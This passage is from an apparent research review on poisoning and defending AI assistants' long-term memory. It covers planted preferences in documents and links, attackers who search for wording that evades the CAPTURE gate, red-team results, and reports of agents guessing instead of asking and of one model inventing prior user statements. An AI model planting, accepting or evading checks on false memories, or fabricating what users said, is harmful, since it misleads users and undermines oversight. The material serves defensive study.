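| Is this only for stand-ups? | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| From now on, only for stand-ups, or neither? | 0.95 | 0.27 |

The last question is the most useful because it distinguishes a lasting change from a local one in a single turn. "Neither" covers both a joke and a planted claim, but this doesn't harm the stored preference because the assistant should keep the old note in both cases. A separate option such as "I didn't ask for this" would also warn the assistant about the file or web page the claim came from.

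This method gives a question credit for resolving any doubt, even if the answer wouldn't change what the assistant does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called REVOIR. It keeps several weighted guesses about what the user wants. For each possible question, it simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates how good its response would then be. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. An assistant that is unsure whether its user wants brevity in stand-ups or in all meetings would have no reason to ask about that before suggesting a recipe.

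On ambiguous questions, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR with GPT-5.4-mini but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' hidden preferences when it also had examples of other users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues haven't tested it with real users.

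The assistant can also use answers to infer preferences it never asks about. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, trained a small statistical model on which preferences tend to occur together across people. Someone who dislikes a conversational tone, for instance, is more likely to want formal definitions. The system, CAPE, uses each answer to update its estimate of the user's whole profile and to choose the next question. After five questions, its responses achieved 80.8% of the improvement a complete profile would bring, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by trial and error.

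However, using the population's average preferences achieved about 75.5% without any questions, so the five questions added only about five points. Bose and colleagues designed CAPE for users with no relevant history and haven't tested it on preferences that change. CAPE seems most useful to a long-running assistant when a user begins a new kind of task.

### Wording a question

*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) distinguishes matters the user is the authority on, such as intentions and preferences, from those the assistant should check elsewhere, such as schedules and software versions. It recommends asking the user when it is unclear what a statement refers to, where it applies or how long it should last.

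The user also needs to know where the claim came from. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticizes permission prompts that say little more than "Allow this action?", because people have to guess the rest. "Update your preferences?" would be just as uninformative. A better question might be, "The README you opened on Tuesday says you prefer short summaries with no code. Do you want that everywhere, only for this project, or not at all?" A user who has never expressed that preference has a good chance of noticing the problem.

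Wording that implies the user has already agreed would defeat the purpose of asking. For example, "Shall I keep my answers short, as you asked?" presents the planted claim as a fact. Bose and colleagues saw an extreme version of this in one of their comparison models. With a cooperative simulated user that elaborated on each answer, the model learned to invent things the user had said earlier, and the simulated user went along with them. Real people might object more often, but few remember exactly what they told an assistant months ago. The permission prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) avoid a similar problem by describing the action without recommending approval.

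### How often models ask

Without special training or instructions, language models seldom ask the user for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When the models had to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most recognized a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80%. But when they had to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

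Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less. Su and Cardie didn't test stored memories, but these might have a similar effect, since they also give a model enough material to produce a plausible answer.

More recent agents also tend to guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. Reviewers examined 78 runs by four agents that ended with the right result although the request was ambiguous. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while at least two readings of the request still called for different choices. It received a clarifying answer first in only three. A benchmark that scores only the result would count all 78 as successes.

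More reasoning doesn't seem to solve this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models generally asked for less clarification when they reasoned for longer, and appeared to use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer. An assistant therefore probably needs an explicit rule for when to ask.

### What users do after a question

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how questions affect real people. The study gave 180 participants everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half received a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one recommended lock met the participant's wish to install it personally but would arrive after the deadline.

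| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, although they did not trust the assistant more in general. They also accepted more recommendations, which was partly reasonable because the recommendations followed the preferences they had just given. But they accepted more of the faulty recommendations too, especially when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in a part covered by a question and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere.

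For an assistant with memory, this means a question can make later mistakes harder to catch. A user who has just answered a question about stand-ups may assume the assistant now understands their meetings, and may not notice if it saves the preference with the wrong scope. The assistant could reduce this risk by telling the user what it has saved, such as "I'll keep answers short in stand-ups and detailed everywhere else." Zheng and colleagues studied single decisions, so it is unclear whether the effect would persist over months of use.

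### Interruptions and approval by habit

One question in twelve turns may be too many. Someone who sends forty messages in an afternoon could face three questions about their preferences, on top of any the assistant needs to ask about the work itself. A question is also more annoying in the middle of a stand-up meeting than at the end of the day. An assistant could hold uncertain claims without acting on them, then ask about several together at a convenient moment.

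Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permission prompts for AI agents, only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Research on older software, summarized in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), found that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs without much thought.

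The condition for asking is unreliable when users approve out of habit, because it assumes that answers are equally accurate for planted and genuine claims. A user who always says yes is right about every genuine change and wrong about every planted claim. In the earlier example, the claim has a 30% chance of being planted. If half of users approve it without reading and the rest still answer wrongly 8% of the time, wrong answers add 0.19 to the expected loss. Asking itself adds 0.10, for a total of 0.29, which is barely below the 0.30 from accepting the claim without asking. If everyone approved without reading, asking would raise the loss to 0.40.

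Memory questions may get more reliable answers than permission prompts. People know more about how they want the assistant to respond than about what a line of code will do to their files, and they can't just say yes when the options are "everywhere", "only in stand-ups" and "not at all". The assistant should still be careful about inferring a preference from a long run of approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

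### Uncertain users and careful attackers

Some users don't know what they prefer. Slovic's work shows that people often construct a preference when asked for one, so a user may give a confident answer that doesn't last. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) collects 541 cases in which the stored evidence can't settle what a simulated user wants. In 121 of them, the user's behaviour goes back and forth, as when someone adopts a habit, struggles with it, gives it up and tries again. If an assistant asks such a user whether they want morning workouts, the answer will depend on when it asks.

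A question about the present, such as "Do you want a morning workout this week?", is easier to answer accurately than one about the future. The assistant can store the answer with its date and scope, and treat it as strong evidence of what the user wants this week but weak evidence of what they will want next year.

An attacker can also try to avoid triggering a question. Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE against an attacker who knew the entropy threshold and searched for wording that CAPTURE would accept. The search penalized versions likely to make CAPTURE quarantine the claim or ask the user. If an assistant is confident but wrong, it won't ask, so questions can't protect it.

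The assistant could always ask about certain high-stakes changes, however confident it is. For example, it could ask every time before storing a new payment address. An attacker couldn't avoid that question through wording alone, as long as the assistant still recognized what the claim was about. Asking every time would be too intrusive for ordinary preferences about tone or length, so an attacker could still use wording to avoid questions about those.

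### Asking compared with waiting or following the request for now

Instead of asking, an unsure assistant can quarantine the claim, or it can follow the request this time and leave the stored preference unchanged, which makes a mistake easy to reverse.

| Response | If the user has really changed | If the claim is planted | Burden on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | The new preference can apply at once | An attentive user rejects it | An interruption |
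| Quarantine | The user waits for more evidence to build up | It expires unless something supports it | None at first |
| Follow it once and keep the old note | The user has to repeat the request | It affects one answer | A correction if the guess is wrong |

*Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that can apply a request to a single occasion. In one example, a user who usually spends forty dollars on snacks says "only sixty tonight". The assistant applies the new limit to that evening's order and keeps forty as the usual budget. It saves a lasting preference only when the user explicitly states one or asks it to remember something, and it replaces what it has saved only after an explicit correction. This rule handles temporary requests well, but it would miss the preference of a new manager who asks for short answers every day without ever calling it a preference.

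When users can easily correct a response, asking first is often not worth it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that in this case REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections was also lower. Answering without asking suits the stand-up request, since a user who wanted more detail can say so.

The assistant can rely on the user to correct a mistake only if the user can notice it and undo it. A missing explanation is easy to overlook, and a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to undo, so in such cases the assistant should ask before it acts. Quarantine suits a preference that appears only in a document and doesn't affect the user's current task. If the user later makes a similar request directly, the assistant has a good reason to ask about the quarantined preference, and the user is more likely to understand the question.

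## What limits the harm when a wrong memory gets through?

A planted claim does no harm until it changes what the assistant says or does, and some claims that reach memory never get that far. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, 18.8% of planted claims became available for retrieval in CAPTURE, but only 11.5% altered an answer. The other systems showed a similar gap:

| System | Became retrievable | Altered an answer | Second figure as a share of the first |
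|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the newest statement | 69.0% | 51.6% | 75% |
| StateMem | 48.1% | 34.8% | 72% |
| Trust only the user's channel | 27.5% | 20.0% | 73% |
| CAPTURE | 18.8% | 11.5% | 61% |
| CAPTURE, against an attacker who searches for effective wording | 34.4% | 24.7% | 72% |

Most planted claims that became retrievable altered an answer, so CAPTURE's advantage comes mainly from keeping them out. Its lower share in the last column may arise because it ranks notes for retrieval partly by its confidence in them, so a claim that the gate barely accepted would rank lower. An attacker who searches for wording that the gate accepts with high confidence would avoid the lower ranking. That fits the 72% in the last row, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

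The gap would probably shrink over months of use, because a stored claim has few chances to matter in the short test conversations. A false preference for certain invoicing software could sit unused in memory until the end of the quarter.

### A safety limit that memory can't move

CAPTURE writes eight candidate answers to each message. One model scores how well each candidate suits the user (*r*ₚ), and a separate classifier scores how likely it is to be unsafe (*r*ₛ). CAPTURE then chooses the candidate with the highest value of

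α*r*ₚ − β*r*ₛ, provided that *r*ₛ ≤ τ.

In the tests, α was 1, β was 2 and the limit τ was 0.35. If every candidate exceeds the limit, the assistant refuses to answer.

In an example with invented scores, a stored preference raises a risky answer's suitability score to 0.95, while its risk score is 0.40. A more cautious answer scores 0.30 for suitability and 0.10 for risk. The risky answer would win on weighted totals, 0.15 to 0.10, but it is ruled out because its risk score exceeds the limit of 0.35. Because the classifier never reads the memory, a planted note can make an answer seem more suitable but can't change the limit or make the same answer seem safer.

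Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of removing the limit. Their safety track consists of conversations in which the user wants something that conflicts with a general safety rule.

| | With the limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded on the safety track | 8.0% | 23.0% |
| Harmless requests that the assistant refused | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Genuine changes that the answers followed | 83.5% | 87.5% |
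| Planting attempts that altered an answer | 11.5% | 12.5% |

The limit makes the assistant do four points worse on genuine changes. CAPTURE put 88.2% of these changes into usable memory with or without the limit, so the loss arises when the assistant answers. It has recorded what the user now wants but doesn't act on it, which looks to the user the same as not having noticed. The researchers set the limit to catch at least 95% of harmful responses, and a looser one would presumably recover some of the loss. Cutting successful attacks by 15 points seems worth the extra refusals for an assistant that people might use to do something dangerous, but less so for one that only helps with recipes.

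The limit does little against planted preferences, because most of them aren't unsafe by the classifier's standards. A safety classifier would have no grounds to flag a short summary without code, or a recommendation for one of the companies that Microsoft found planting instructions in links. Hossain and colleagues credit the limit with stopping most successful poisoning from producing harmful output, but that covers only harm the classifier can detect. An agent that makes payments would need separate limits on its actions.

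### Finding the memory behind an answer

Someone who gets a strange answer needs to know which memory caused it. A list of the notes that the assistant retrieved isn't enough, since it may have retrieved a note and ignored it. CAPTURE therefore runs a test. It takes up to three of the notes cited for an answer, removes each in turn and generates the answer again. The influence of a note is

*U*(answer with the note) − *U*(answer without the note),

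where *U* is the score for how well the answer suits the user. If removing a note leaves the answer unchanged, CAPTURE drops it from the explanation. If it keeps retrieving a note that changes nothing, it ranks that note lower in future.

To check CAPTURE's explanations, annotators marked which notes were necessary for each of 960 answers. Evidence F1 combines the share of cited notes that were necessary with the share of necessary notes that CAPTURE cited, and a perfect score is 1. CAPTURE scored 0.79 with the audit and 0.58 without it. The annotators scored 0.82 against each other, so the audited explanations come close to what a second person would have given.

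The size of a note's influence is a weaker guide to whether the note is necessary. Its AUC was 0.718, which means a randomly chosen necessary note has more influence than a randomly chosen unnecessary one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Duplicate notes are a likely weakness of the audit. If two notes both record a wish for short answers, removing either one leaves the answer short, so the audit could miss the influence of both. This matters for planted memories because, as Yang and colleagues found, agents often write copies of them. Removing related notes together would help, but the assistant would first have to recognize that they were related.

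The audit also adds about a second to each turn (2,480 milliseconds, compared with 1,450 without it), more than any other part of CAPTURE. By itself, it barely reduces the share of planting attempts that alter an answer, from 12.1% to 11.5%. That makes sense, because the audit demotes notes that have no effect on answers, and a successful planted note does affect them. Its main use is to show the user which note to delete.

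A correct memory can change an answer a lot, as a nut allergy should change a recipe. In *ConMem* (2026), an auditor reads the user's history and two answers, one written with the memory and one without, then labels the memory's effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. Risky effects include those of memories that the history doesn't support or that belong to someone else. The auditor could therefore catch a colleague's preference that the assistant has attributed to the user. A laundered claim would be harder to catch, because the history contains a message from the user that seems to support it.

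When adding a memory changes a model's answer, the cause could be the memory's content or simply the presence of extra text. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested this with an irrelevant memory about houseplants, which had no detectable effect across six models on which news outlets they cited. Some memories about the user's politics or attitude to the media shifted the citations by about 35 percentage points compared with the houseplant memory. At least in that setting, the shift came from the content of the memory.

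### Undoing a wrong memory

Suppose the user from week six discovers after three months that the request for short answers came from the README. If the assistant kept its old note about detailed explanations, it can restore that note. Otherwise, the user has to remember the preference and state it again.

A version history helps only after someone notices the problem, so a planted claim can still influence the assistant until then. StateMem keeps a full version history and is still easy to poison.

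The assistant also needs a record of each note's source. By the time the user finds the README's request, the assistant may have written "prefers brevity" in a project summary and left the explanations out of a report. If each note lists the notes and files it came from, the assistant can find everything that depended on the README. Otherwise, the user may delete one note and leave its copies in place.

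The assistant should also record why it stops using a note. HabitusMem's status field already separates a preference that has changed from one that the user wants the assistant to stop using. A planted claim needs a third status because it was never true. When the assistant retires a planted claim, it should restore the older preference that the claim replaced, which would stay retired if the preference had actually changed.

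This kind of record conflicts with deletion, because an assistant can't keep every version and also forget what the user wants deleted. Deletion can also leave traces. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) studied memory stored as a model's internal data about earlier parts of a conversation. Removing the data for one exchange led Gemma 3 to reveal fewer deleted answers than telling it to forget them did. But a specialized attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange. Ramesh points out that the exchange may already have influenced the remaining data. Similarly, deleting a planted claim from written notes can leave its influence in a summary the assistant wrote while the claim was still in memory.

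### What users can see and change

In commercial products, finding and undoing a wrong memory is largely up to the user. The table is based on help pages from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it writes memories | Keeps updating a summary; an older version uses a list of saved items | Saves topics during the conversation | Saves what the user enters or asks it to remember |
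| What the user can read and correct | A high-level summary, which may leave details out | Every topic | Every saved item |
| What appears with an answer | A list of sources, which may be incomplete | Links to any past chats it refers to | A "Your saved info" label, which is occasionally wrong |
| Notice of a new memory | For saved memories | For sensitive topics | Not mentioned |
| Earlier versions | On some plans and platforms | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

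ChatGPT's source list comes closest to what a user would need to trace a planted memory. It can include past chats, saved memories, files and emails, and the user can often open a source or mark it as irrelevant. OpenAI doesn't explain how ChatGPT chooses what to list, so a listed source may have been available to ChatGPT without changing the answer.

According to one OpenAI help page, ChatGPT tells users when it saves or updates a saved memory. The main memory page doesn't mention these notices, and the wording doesn't cover the summary that ChatGPT keeps updating in the background, so a false preference could enter the summary without the user being told. Saved memories last until the user deletes them, whereas details drawn from past chats can change over time, according to OpenAI. If a link gets ChatGPT to save a company as a trusted source, that false memory would therefore remain until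 the user deletes it.

Claude's memory is easier to inspect in full. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes it as a list of short files that users can read, edit or delete, and a correction applies to every later conversation. Claude shares this memory with Cowork, a product that carries out longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. A correction therefore reaches both, but so would a false claim that Claude picked up from a document during a task. Anthropic doesn't say whether each memory file records the message or document it came from, which a user would need to know to recognize a planted memory.

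Anthropic also rules out some memories. Claude doesn't save financial account numbers, even on request, so an attacker shouldn't be able to plant a false one for paying invoices. A false email address for the accounts department might still get through.

Gemini can also draw on past chats and connected apps such as Gmail. Google promises only that Gemini "will try" to explain which connected information it used (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). Users can ask for more detail, and 9to5Google (2026) reports that they can also ask whether an answer used past chats. The reply is the model's own account of what it did, which is weaker evidence than removing the information and seeing what changes. Gemini's "Try without personalization" button lets users do this, as a rough version of CAPTURE's audit. The button removes all personal information at once, so it can show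 that some of that information affected the answer but not which memory did.

Gemini may have more controls than these. By late November 2026, Google's help index also listed an article about viewing and managing a memory summary.

Deleting a memory can be surprisingly difficult in all three products. The false preference may remain even after the user deletes the conversation about the README. ChatGPT can keep a saved memory after the user deletes the chat it came from, and Claude also keeps its memories when the user deletes the conversation. To remove information that came from a connected app, Google tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because either could supply the information again.

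ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is closer to retraction, because it makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but leaves the source in place. Claude users can reset their whole memory. This removes a false preference they can't find, but it also deletes everything true and can't be undone. Pausing memory is safer while they look for the false preference, because Claude keeps its notes but stops using them.

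### When a thin history becomes a fixed profile

A memory can also be wrong when nobody has planted anything and all the evidence is real. Woodward gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf, when the parent goes there because their son plays. Hossain and colleagues warn more generally that an assistant can turn a sparse history into a fixed claim about who someone is.

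The safeguards against planting don't help much here. The photos come from the user's own account, so they would pass a source check. They don't contradict any stored preference, so nothing prompts the assistant to ask. Each weekend at the course makes matters worse by adding more photos. Woodward also warns that Gemini may struggle with changes such as divorce. Years of photos and emails may document the marriage, while only a few recent messages mention that it has ended.

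One way to limit the harm is to keep certain conclusions out of memory. The released version of Hossain and colleagues' CAPTURE uses a fixed rule, rather than the model's judgment, to stop the extractor from writing claims about protected attributes, which usually include religion and ethnicity. Claude leaves out health, beliefs and similar topics unless the user turns them on. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details unless the user explicitly asks. Training may be less dependable than a fixed rule, since Zaman and Hoque found diagnostic traits in ChatGPT's memory.

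Leaving whole topics out of memory also has a drawback. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude can take into account when suggesting recipes if the user has turned on sensitive topics. With the default setting, the user has to mention the allergy again, and forgetting it could do more harm than a wrong guess about golf.

For ordinary interests, the assistant could store what it observed instead of what it concluded. Storing "many photos at a golf course, often with a son" instead of "loves golf" leaves room for the right explanation. The parent can correct Gemini by saying "I don't like golf", but only after an answer has revealed the mistake, as a suggestion for a golfing holiday would. If Gemini instead left out the museums that the parent would have preferred, the answer wouldn't reveal the mistake.

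## How are these methods tested, and how well do they do?

An assistant that never stores anything can't be poisoned, so a test that counts only successful attacks will give it a perfect score. *MemPoison* (2026), an attack benchmark, includes for comparison a system that rejects every proposed memory. This system blocks every attack, but it correctly answers only 2.2% of questions that depend on a legitimate update. Other tests favour the opposite policy. In one task from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user states a preference and later replaces it, and the newer preference is always correct. An assistant that always trusts the latest statement would do well on that task, but it would also accept any planted claim.

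### What a fair test needs

A fair test includes everything that can cause a contradiction: genuine preference changes, context shifts, planted claims, and harmless noise such as jokes and typos. Testers simulate users mainly because they need to know the true cause of each contradiction.

Ideally, the same test history includes genuine preference changes, context shifts and planted memories. If planted memories appeared only in conversations with fetched documents, and genuine changes only in conversations without them, an assistant could score well just by distrusting documents. The test wouldn't show what the assistant does when a user writes a new preference in a shared file.

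A mixed history can also reveal errors that occur only when two things go wrong. *MemSecBench* (2026) gives the example of a supplier's PDF in which an attacker has written payment instructions that apply only until June 30. If the assistant stores the instructions without the date, it has both accepted a planted claim and turned a temporary arrangement into a standing rule.

The score should cover both false acceptance and false rejection. According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), most papers on memory defences report how many attacks succeed but little about how much the defences impair ordinary use. It cites a prompt-injection detector whose false alarms cut GPT-4o's success rate on tasks without any attack from 69.0% to 41.5%.

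*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested a published defence, A-MemGuard, on a memory that several agents share. With one family of models, the defence withheld a third of the true claims. It rejected none of the false ones, because each came with source text that seemed to support it.

Questions to the user need a limit too. Without one, an assistant could avoid nearly every error in a simulation by asking about everything.

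### What existing tests leave out

LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two widely used benchmarks from 2024, mainly test whether an assistant can recall what someone said. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about ten long dialogues. *Harness the Memory* (2026) points out that none of LoCoMo's five question types concerns a changed fact or a contradiction. One type is called "adversarial", but it tests whether the assistant admits that the dialogue doesn't contain an answer.

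LongMemEval includes questions about facts that have changed, but it may not suit an assistant that retires old facts. The system in *Fortunate Recall* (2026) lost 6.4 points on these questions. The paper attributes the loss to facts that the system had rightly removed but the benchmark still required. Developers have an interest in such an explanation, but a recall test could well penalize correct forgetting.

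Newer tests cover more of the problem. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) includes preferences that change and preferences that differ between a user's work and personal life. *HABIT-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can use weak evidence to infer a habit, its scope, its exceptions and whether it still holds.

Attack tests track what happens to planted material. MPBench, by Dash and colleagues, measures how often agents store it and how often it affects later sessions. MemoryDojo, by Yang and colleagues, also has the agent answer a LongMemEval question after some of its task sequences, which would expose an agent that had stopped remembering. Neither test is built around a user whose preferences change.

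Xiong and colleagues score an agent both on keeping valid information available and on rejecting invalid information, but they spread the cases over three benchmarks. GovMem-Bench, from *When Not to Write Memory* (2026), comes closer to a mixed test because it combines true, outdated, out-of-scope and adversarial claims, with some of the false ones appearing in several copies. It also measures how many uncertain cases a system passes to people for review. However, the claims come from records of agents' work, so they contain little information about what a user wants.

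| Test | What it measures | What it lacks for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Recall from long dialogues | Changed facts and planted claims |
| LongMemEval | Recall, including the current value of changed facts | Planted claims |
| HorizonBench | Inferring a new preference after a life event | Planted claims |
| MPBench and MemoryDojo | Storage and later effects of planted material | Genuine changes in preference |
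| GovMem-Bench | Separating true claims from outdated, out-of-scope and adversarial ones | A user's preferences |

### How D-PREFGUARD works

Hossain and colleagues built their own benchmark, D-PREFGUARD, because they found no existing data that separated a genuine change from a context shift, a joke and an attack. It contains 2,400 conversations of 12 to 20 turns, five for each of 480 simulated users. Each user has one conversation in each of five tracks:

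- In the stationary track, the user's preferences never change, so any update is a mistake.
- In the drift track, preferences change abruptly, gradually, back and forth over time, or between settings.
- In the noise track, the user is sarcastic, makes typing errors or gives weak hints.
- In the contamination track, an attacker makes one to three attempts to plant a claim. A third of the conversations use documents and tool results, a third use poisoned summaries, and a third use laundered claims.
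- In the safety track, the user wants something that conflicts with a general safety rule.

A program sets when a preference changes and what the memory should do at each step, and a language model writes all the conversations to match. The users' profiles come from three existing personalization datasets.

The researchers used 288 users for training, 96 for development and 96 for the final test, which has 480 conversations. The three groups share no users, topics or attack templates. Qwen and Mixtral models wrote the training and development conversations, and a Llama model wrote the test conversations, so a system can't pass just by recognizing one model's style.

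Three annotators checked 300 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.73 on which track a conversation belonged to and 0.70 on where the change occurred. The program's labels for individual events were less certain. In the separate sample of 720 events, the program and the human annotators chose the same one of the six memory actions 83.6% of the time, so people would dispute about one in six labels of the kind systems learn from.

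D-PREFGUARD covers genuine preference change, context shifts and planted memories, but it mostly tests each in a separate track. It isn't designed to test what happens when they overlap, such as when a user becomes a manager in the same month that someone plants a false preference.

### Results on the main test

Hossain and colleagues ran every method with two small language models, each with eight billion parameters, and repeated the training three times. The table shows the averages. The figures for "Harmless remarks stored" come from the noise track. For the last column, GPT-4.1 compared each method's answers with those of the same model without personalization.

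| Method | Planting attempts that altered an answer | Genuine changes followed | Harmless remarks stored | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% | 71.5% |
| Transformer with the same training | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% | 69.3% |
| StateMem | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% | 66.1% |
| Source filter | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% | 61.5% |
| Newest-first retrieval | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% | 63.8% |
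| Full history | 42.6% | 73.4% | 31.5% | 58.7% |
| Perfect knowledge of the user | 0% | 100% | 0% | 82.4% |

CAPTURE does better than the source filter in every column. Newest-first retrieval follows slightly more genuine changes than CAPTURE, but planted claims alter its answers more than four times as often. Giving the model the full history works badly on both measures.

The judge had access to the user's true preferences and agreed with the majority of three human raters 87.4% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 91.2% of the time. A system with perfect knowledge would win 82.4% of comparisons, where 50% means no improvement. CAPTURE achieves about two-thirds of the possible gain from 50% to 82.4%.

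Small differences in the table mean little. The test has only 132 genuine changes, so the 1.4-point gap between CAPTURE and the Transformer amounts to about two of them. CAPTURE's 11.5% poisoning rate has a reported 95% confidence interval of 9.7 to 13.4%, which seems too narrow for 192 attempts. It is about the width expected if each of the six runs had used a new set of 192 attempts. A simple calculation from 192 attempts gives roughly 8 to 17%. CAPTURE's advantage over the source filter is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

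How much these differences matter to a user also depends on how common each case is. Suppose 1,000 contradictory statements include 490 genuine changes, 500 harmless remarks and 10 planted claims. At the measured rates, newest-first retrieval would store about 206 of the harmless remarks and let about 5 planted claims alter an answer. CAPTURE would store about 45 of the remarks and let one planted claim alter an answer, but it would miss about 11 more genuine changes. With this invented mix, users would mostly notice that CAPTURE stores fewer of their jokes and slips. Protection from attackers would matter more if planting were common or a single success could do serious damage.

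### Training labels or architecture?

The Transformer gets the same training as CAPTURE but lacks its memory layers and differential equation. Comparing it with StateMem, which doesn't learn from the labels, shows how much of CAPTURE's advantage comes from the labels. The best baseline for this comparison is the version of StateMem that could also ask questions.

| | StateMem with questions | Transformer | CAPTURE |
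|---|---|---|---|
| Planting attempts that altered an answer | 30.5% | 15.9% | 11.5% |
| Genuine changes followed | 82.4% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
| Answers preferred | 67.6% | 69.3% | 71.5% |

About three-quarters of the reduction in poisoning comes with the step from StateMem to the Transformer. That step adds 1.7 points to answer quality, slightly less than the 2.2 points the architecture adds. Neither makes much difference to genuine changes. The difference between StateMem and the Transformer also doesn't reflect the value of the labels alone, because the Transformer can quarantine claims and narrow their scope, which StateMem can't.

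The architecture seems to have a real but modest effect. The 95% interval is 0.6 to 3.9 points for preferred answers and 1.9 to 7.0 points for poisoning. When Hossain and colleagues compared the two systems' choices of action with human labels, CAPTURE scored 0.71 and the Transformer 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance. So CAPTURE may be no better at classifying a claim, and its advantage probably comes from how it stores and uses the claim afterwards.

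The full CAPTURE system adds 2,480 milliseconds a turn, compared with 480 for the source filter. The paper's introduction gives a figure of roughly 630 milliseconds, but that covers only the gate. Users would notice the full delay in a quick chat, though perhaps not while an agent works on a longer task. CAPTURE also processes 3,850 tokens a turn, more than the source filter's 2,720 but far fewer than the 6,800 for the full history.

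### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in the main test don't adapt to the defence. Another attacker adapts by using a copy of CAPTURE to search for effective wording, trying 32 versions of each claim. This attacker has no access to the real system's memory, so it averages over 16 guesses about its current state.

Hossain and colleagues also recruited twelve outsiders to attack the systems. Four were security researchers, four were graduate researchers in language processing and machine learning, and four had experience writing attacks. Each wrote 20 attacks. They knew only that the target was a personalized memory system, which false preference to plant, and which route to use.

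| Method | Attacks in the main test | Attacker who searches for wording | Outside attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 24.7% | 18.3% |
| Transformer | 15.9% | 27.9% | 22.5% |
| Source filter | 20.0% | 22.1% | 26.3% |
| StateMem | 34.8% | 37.2% | 37.1% |
| Newest-first retrieval | 51.6% | Not tested | 50.4% |

Against the attacker who searches for wording, CAPTURE no longer has a clear lead over the source filter. The two differ by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to 7.2, so it's unclear from this test which is safer. CAPTURE's remaining advantage is that it follows more genuine changes.

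This comparison probably makes the source filter look better than it is, because the search changed only the wording, which the filter ignores. An attacker who knew that an assistant used such a filter would try to get users to paste in the claim, though the attacker couldn't force them to. Laundered claims altered an answer 43.6% of the time with the source filter, even without a search, and 38.1% of the time with CAPTURE after the search had raised its rate. Both rates are high, but CAPTURE may still do slightly better on these claims, where the filter is weakest.

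The 24.7% figure isn't a worst case for CAPTURE either, because the attacker searched only 32 versions of a sentence and couldn't change when the claim arrived or build it up gradually.

The outside attackers succeeded against CAPTURE 18.3% of the time (95% interval 14.0 to 23.1%), compared with 11.5% for the benchmark's own attacks, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Half of the attackers spent 2.3 hours or less, and they could not see CAPTURE's answers and improve their attempts. The higher rate may therefore be a better estimate of what skilled people could do with little effort, but it may underestimate what they could do with feedback.

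Most attacks that still work resemble ordinary behaviour. In the main test, laundered claims made up 50.7% of successful attempts, and small, repeated shifts made up another 21%. Making CAPTURE more sensitive to the hints of genuine change it now misses would presumably also make those gradual attacks easier.

### How realistic are simulated histories?

CAPTURE was trained on conversations that one program designed, so it may have learned patterns specific to that program as well as something about users. Hossain and colleagues checked this by withholding entire types of attack and patterns of change from training. The share of answers that the judge preferred fell from 72.3% to 67.1% with Qwen3-8B and from 70.7% to 65.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks succeeded 13.8% and 15.9% of the time, respectively. CAPTURE still comfortably outperformed an unpersonalized model, but some of its performance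 depended on training on similar cases.

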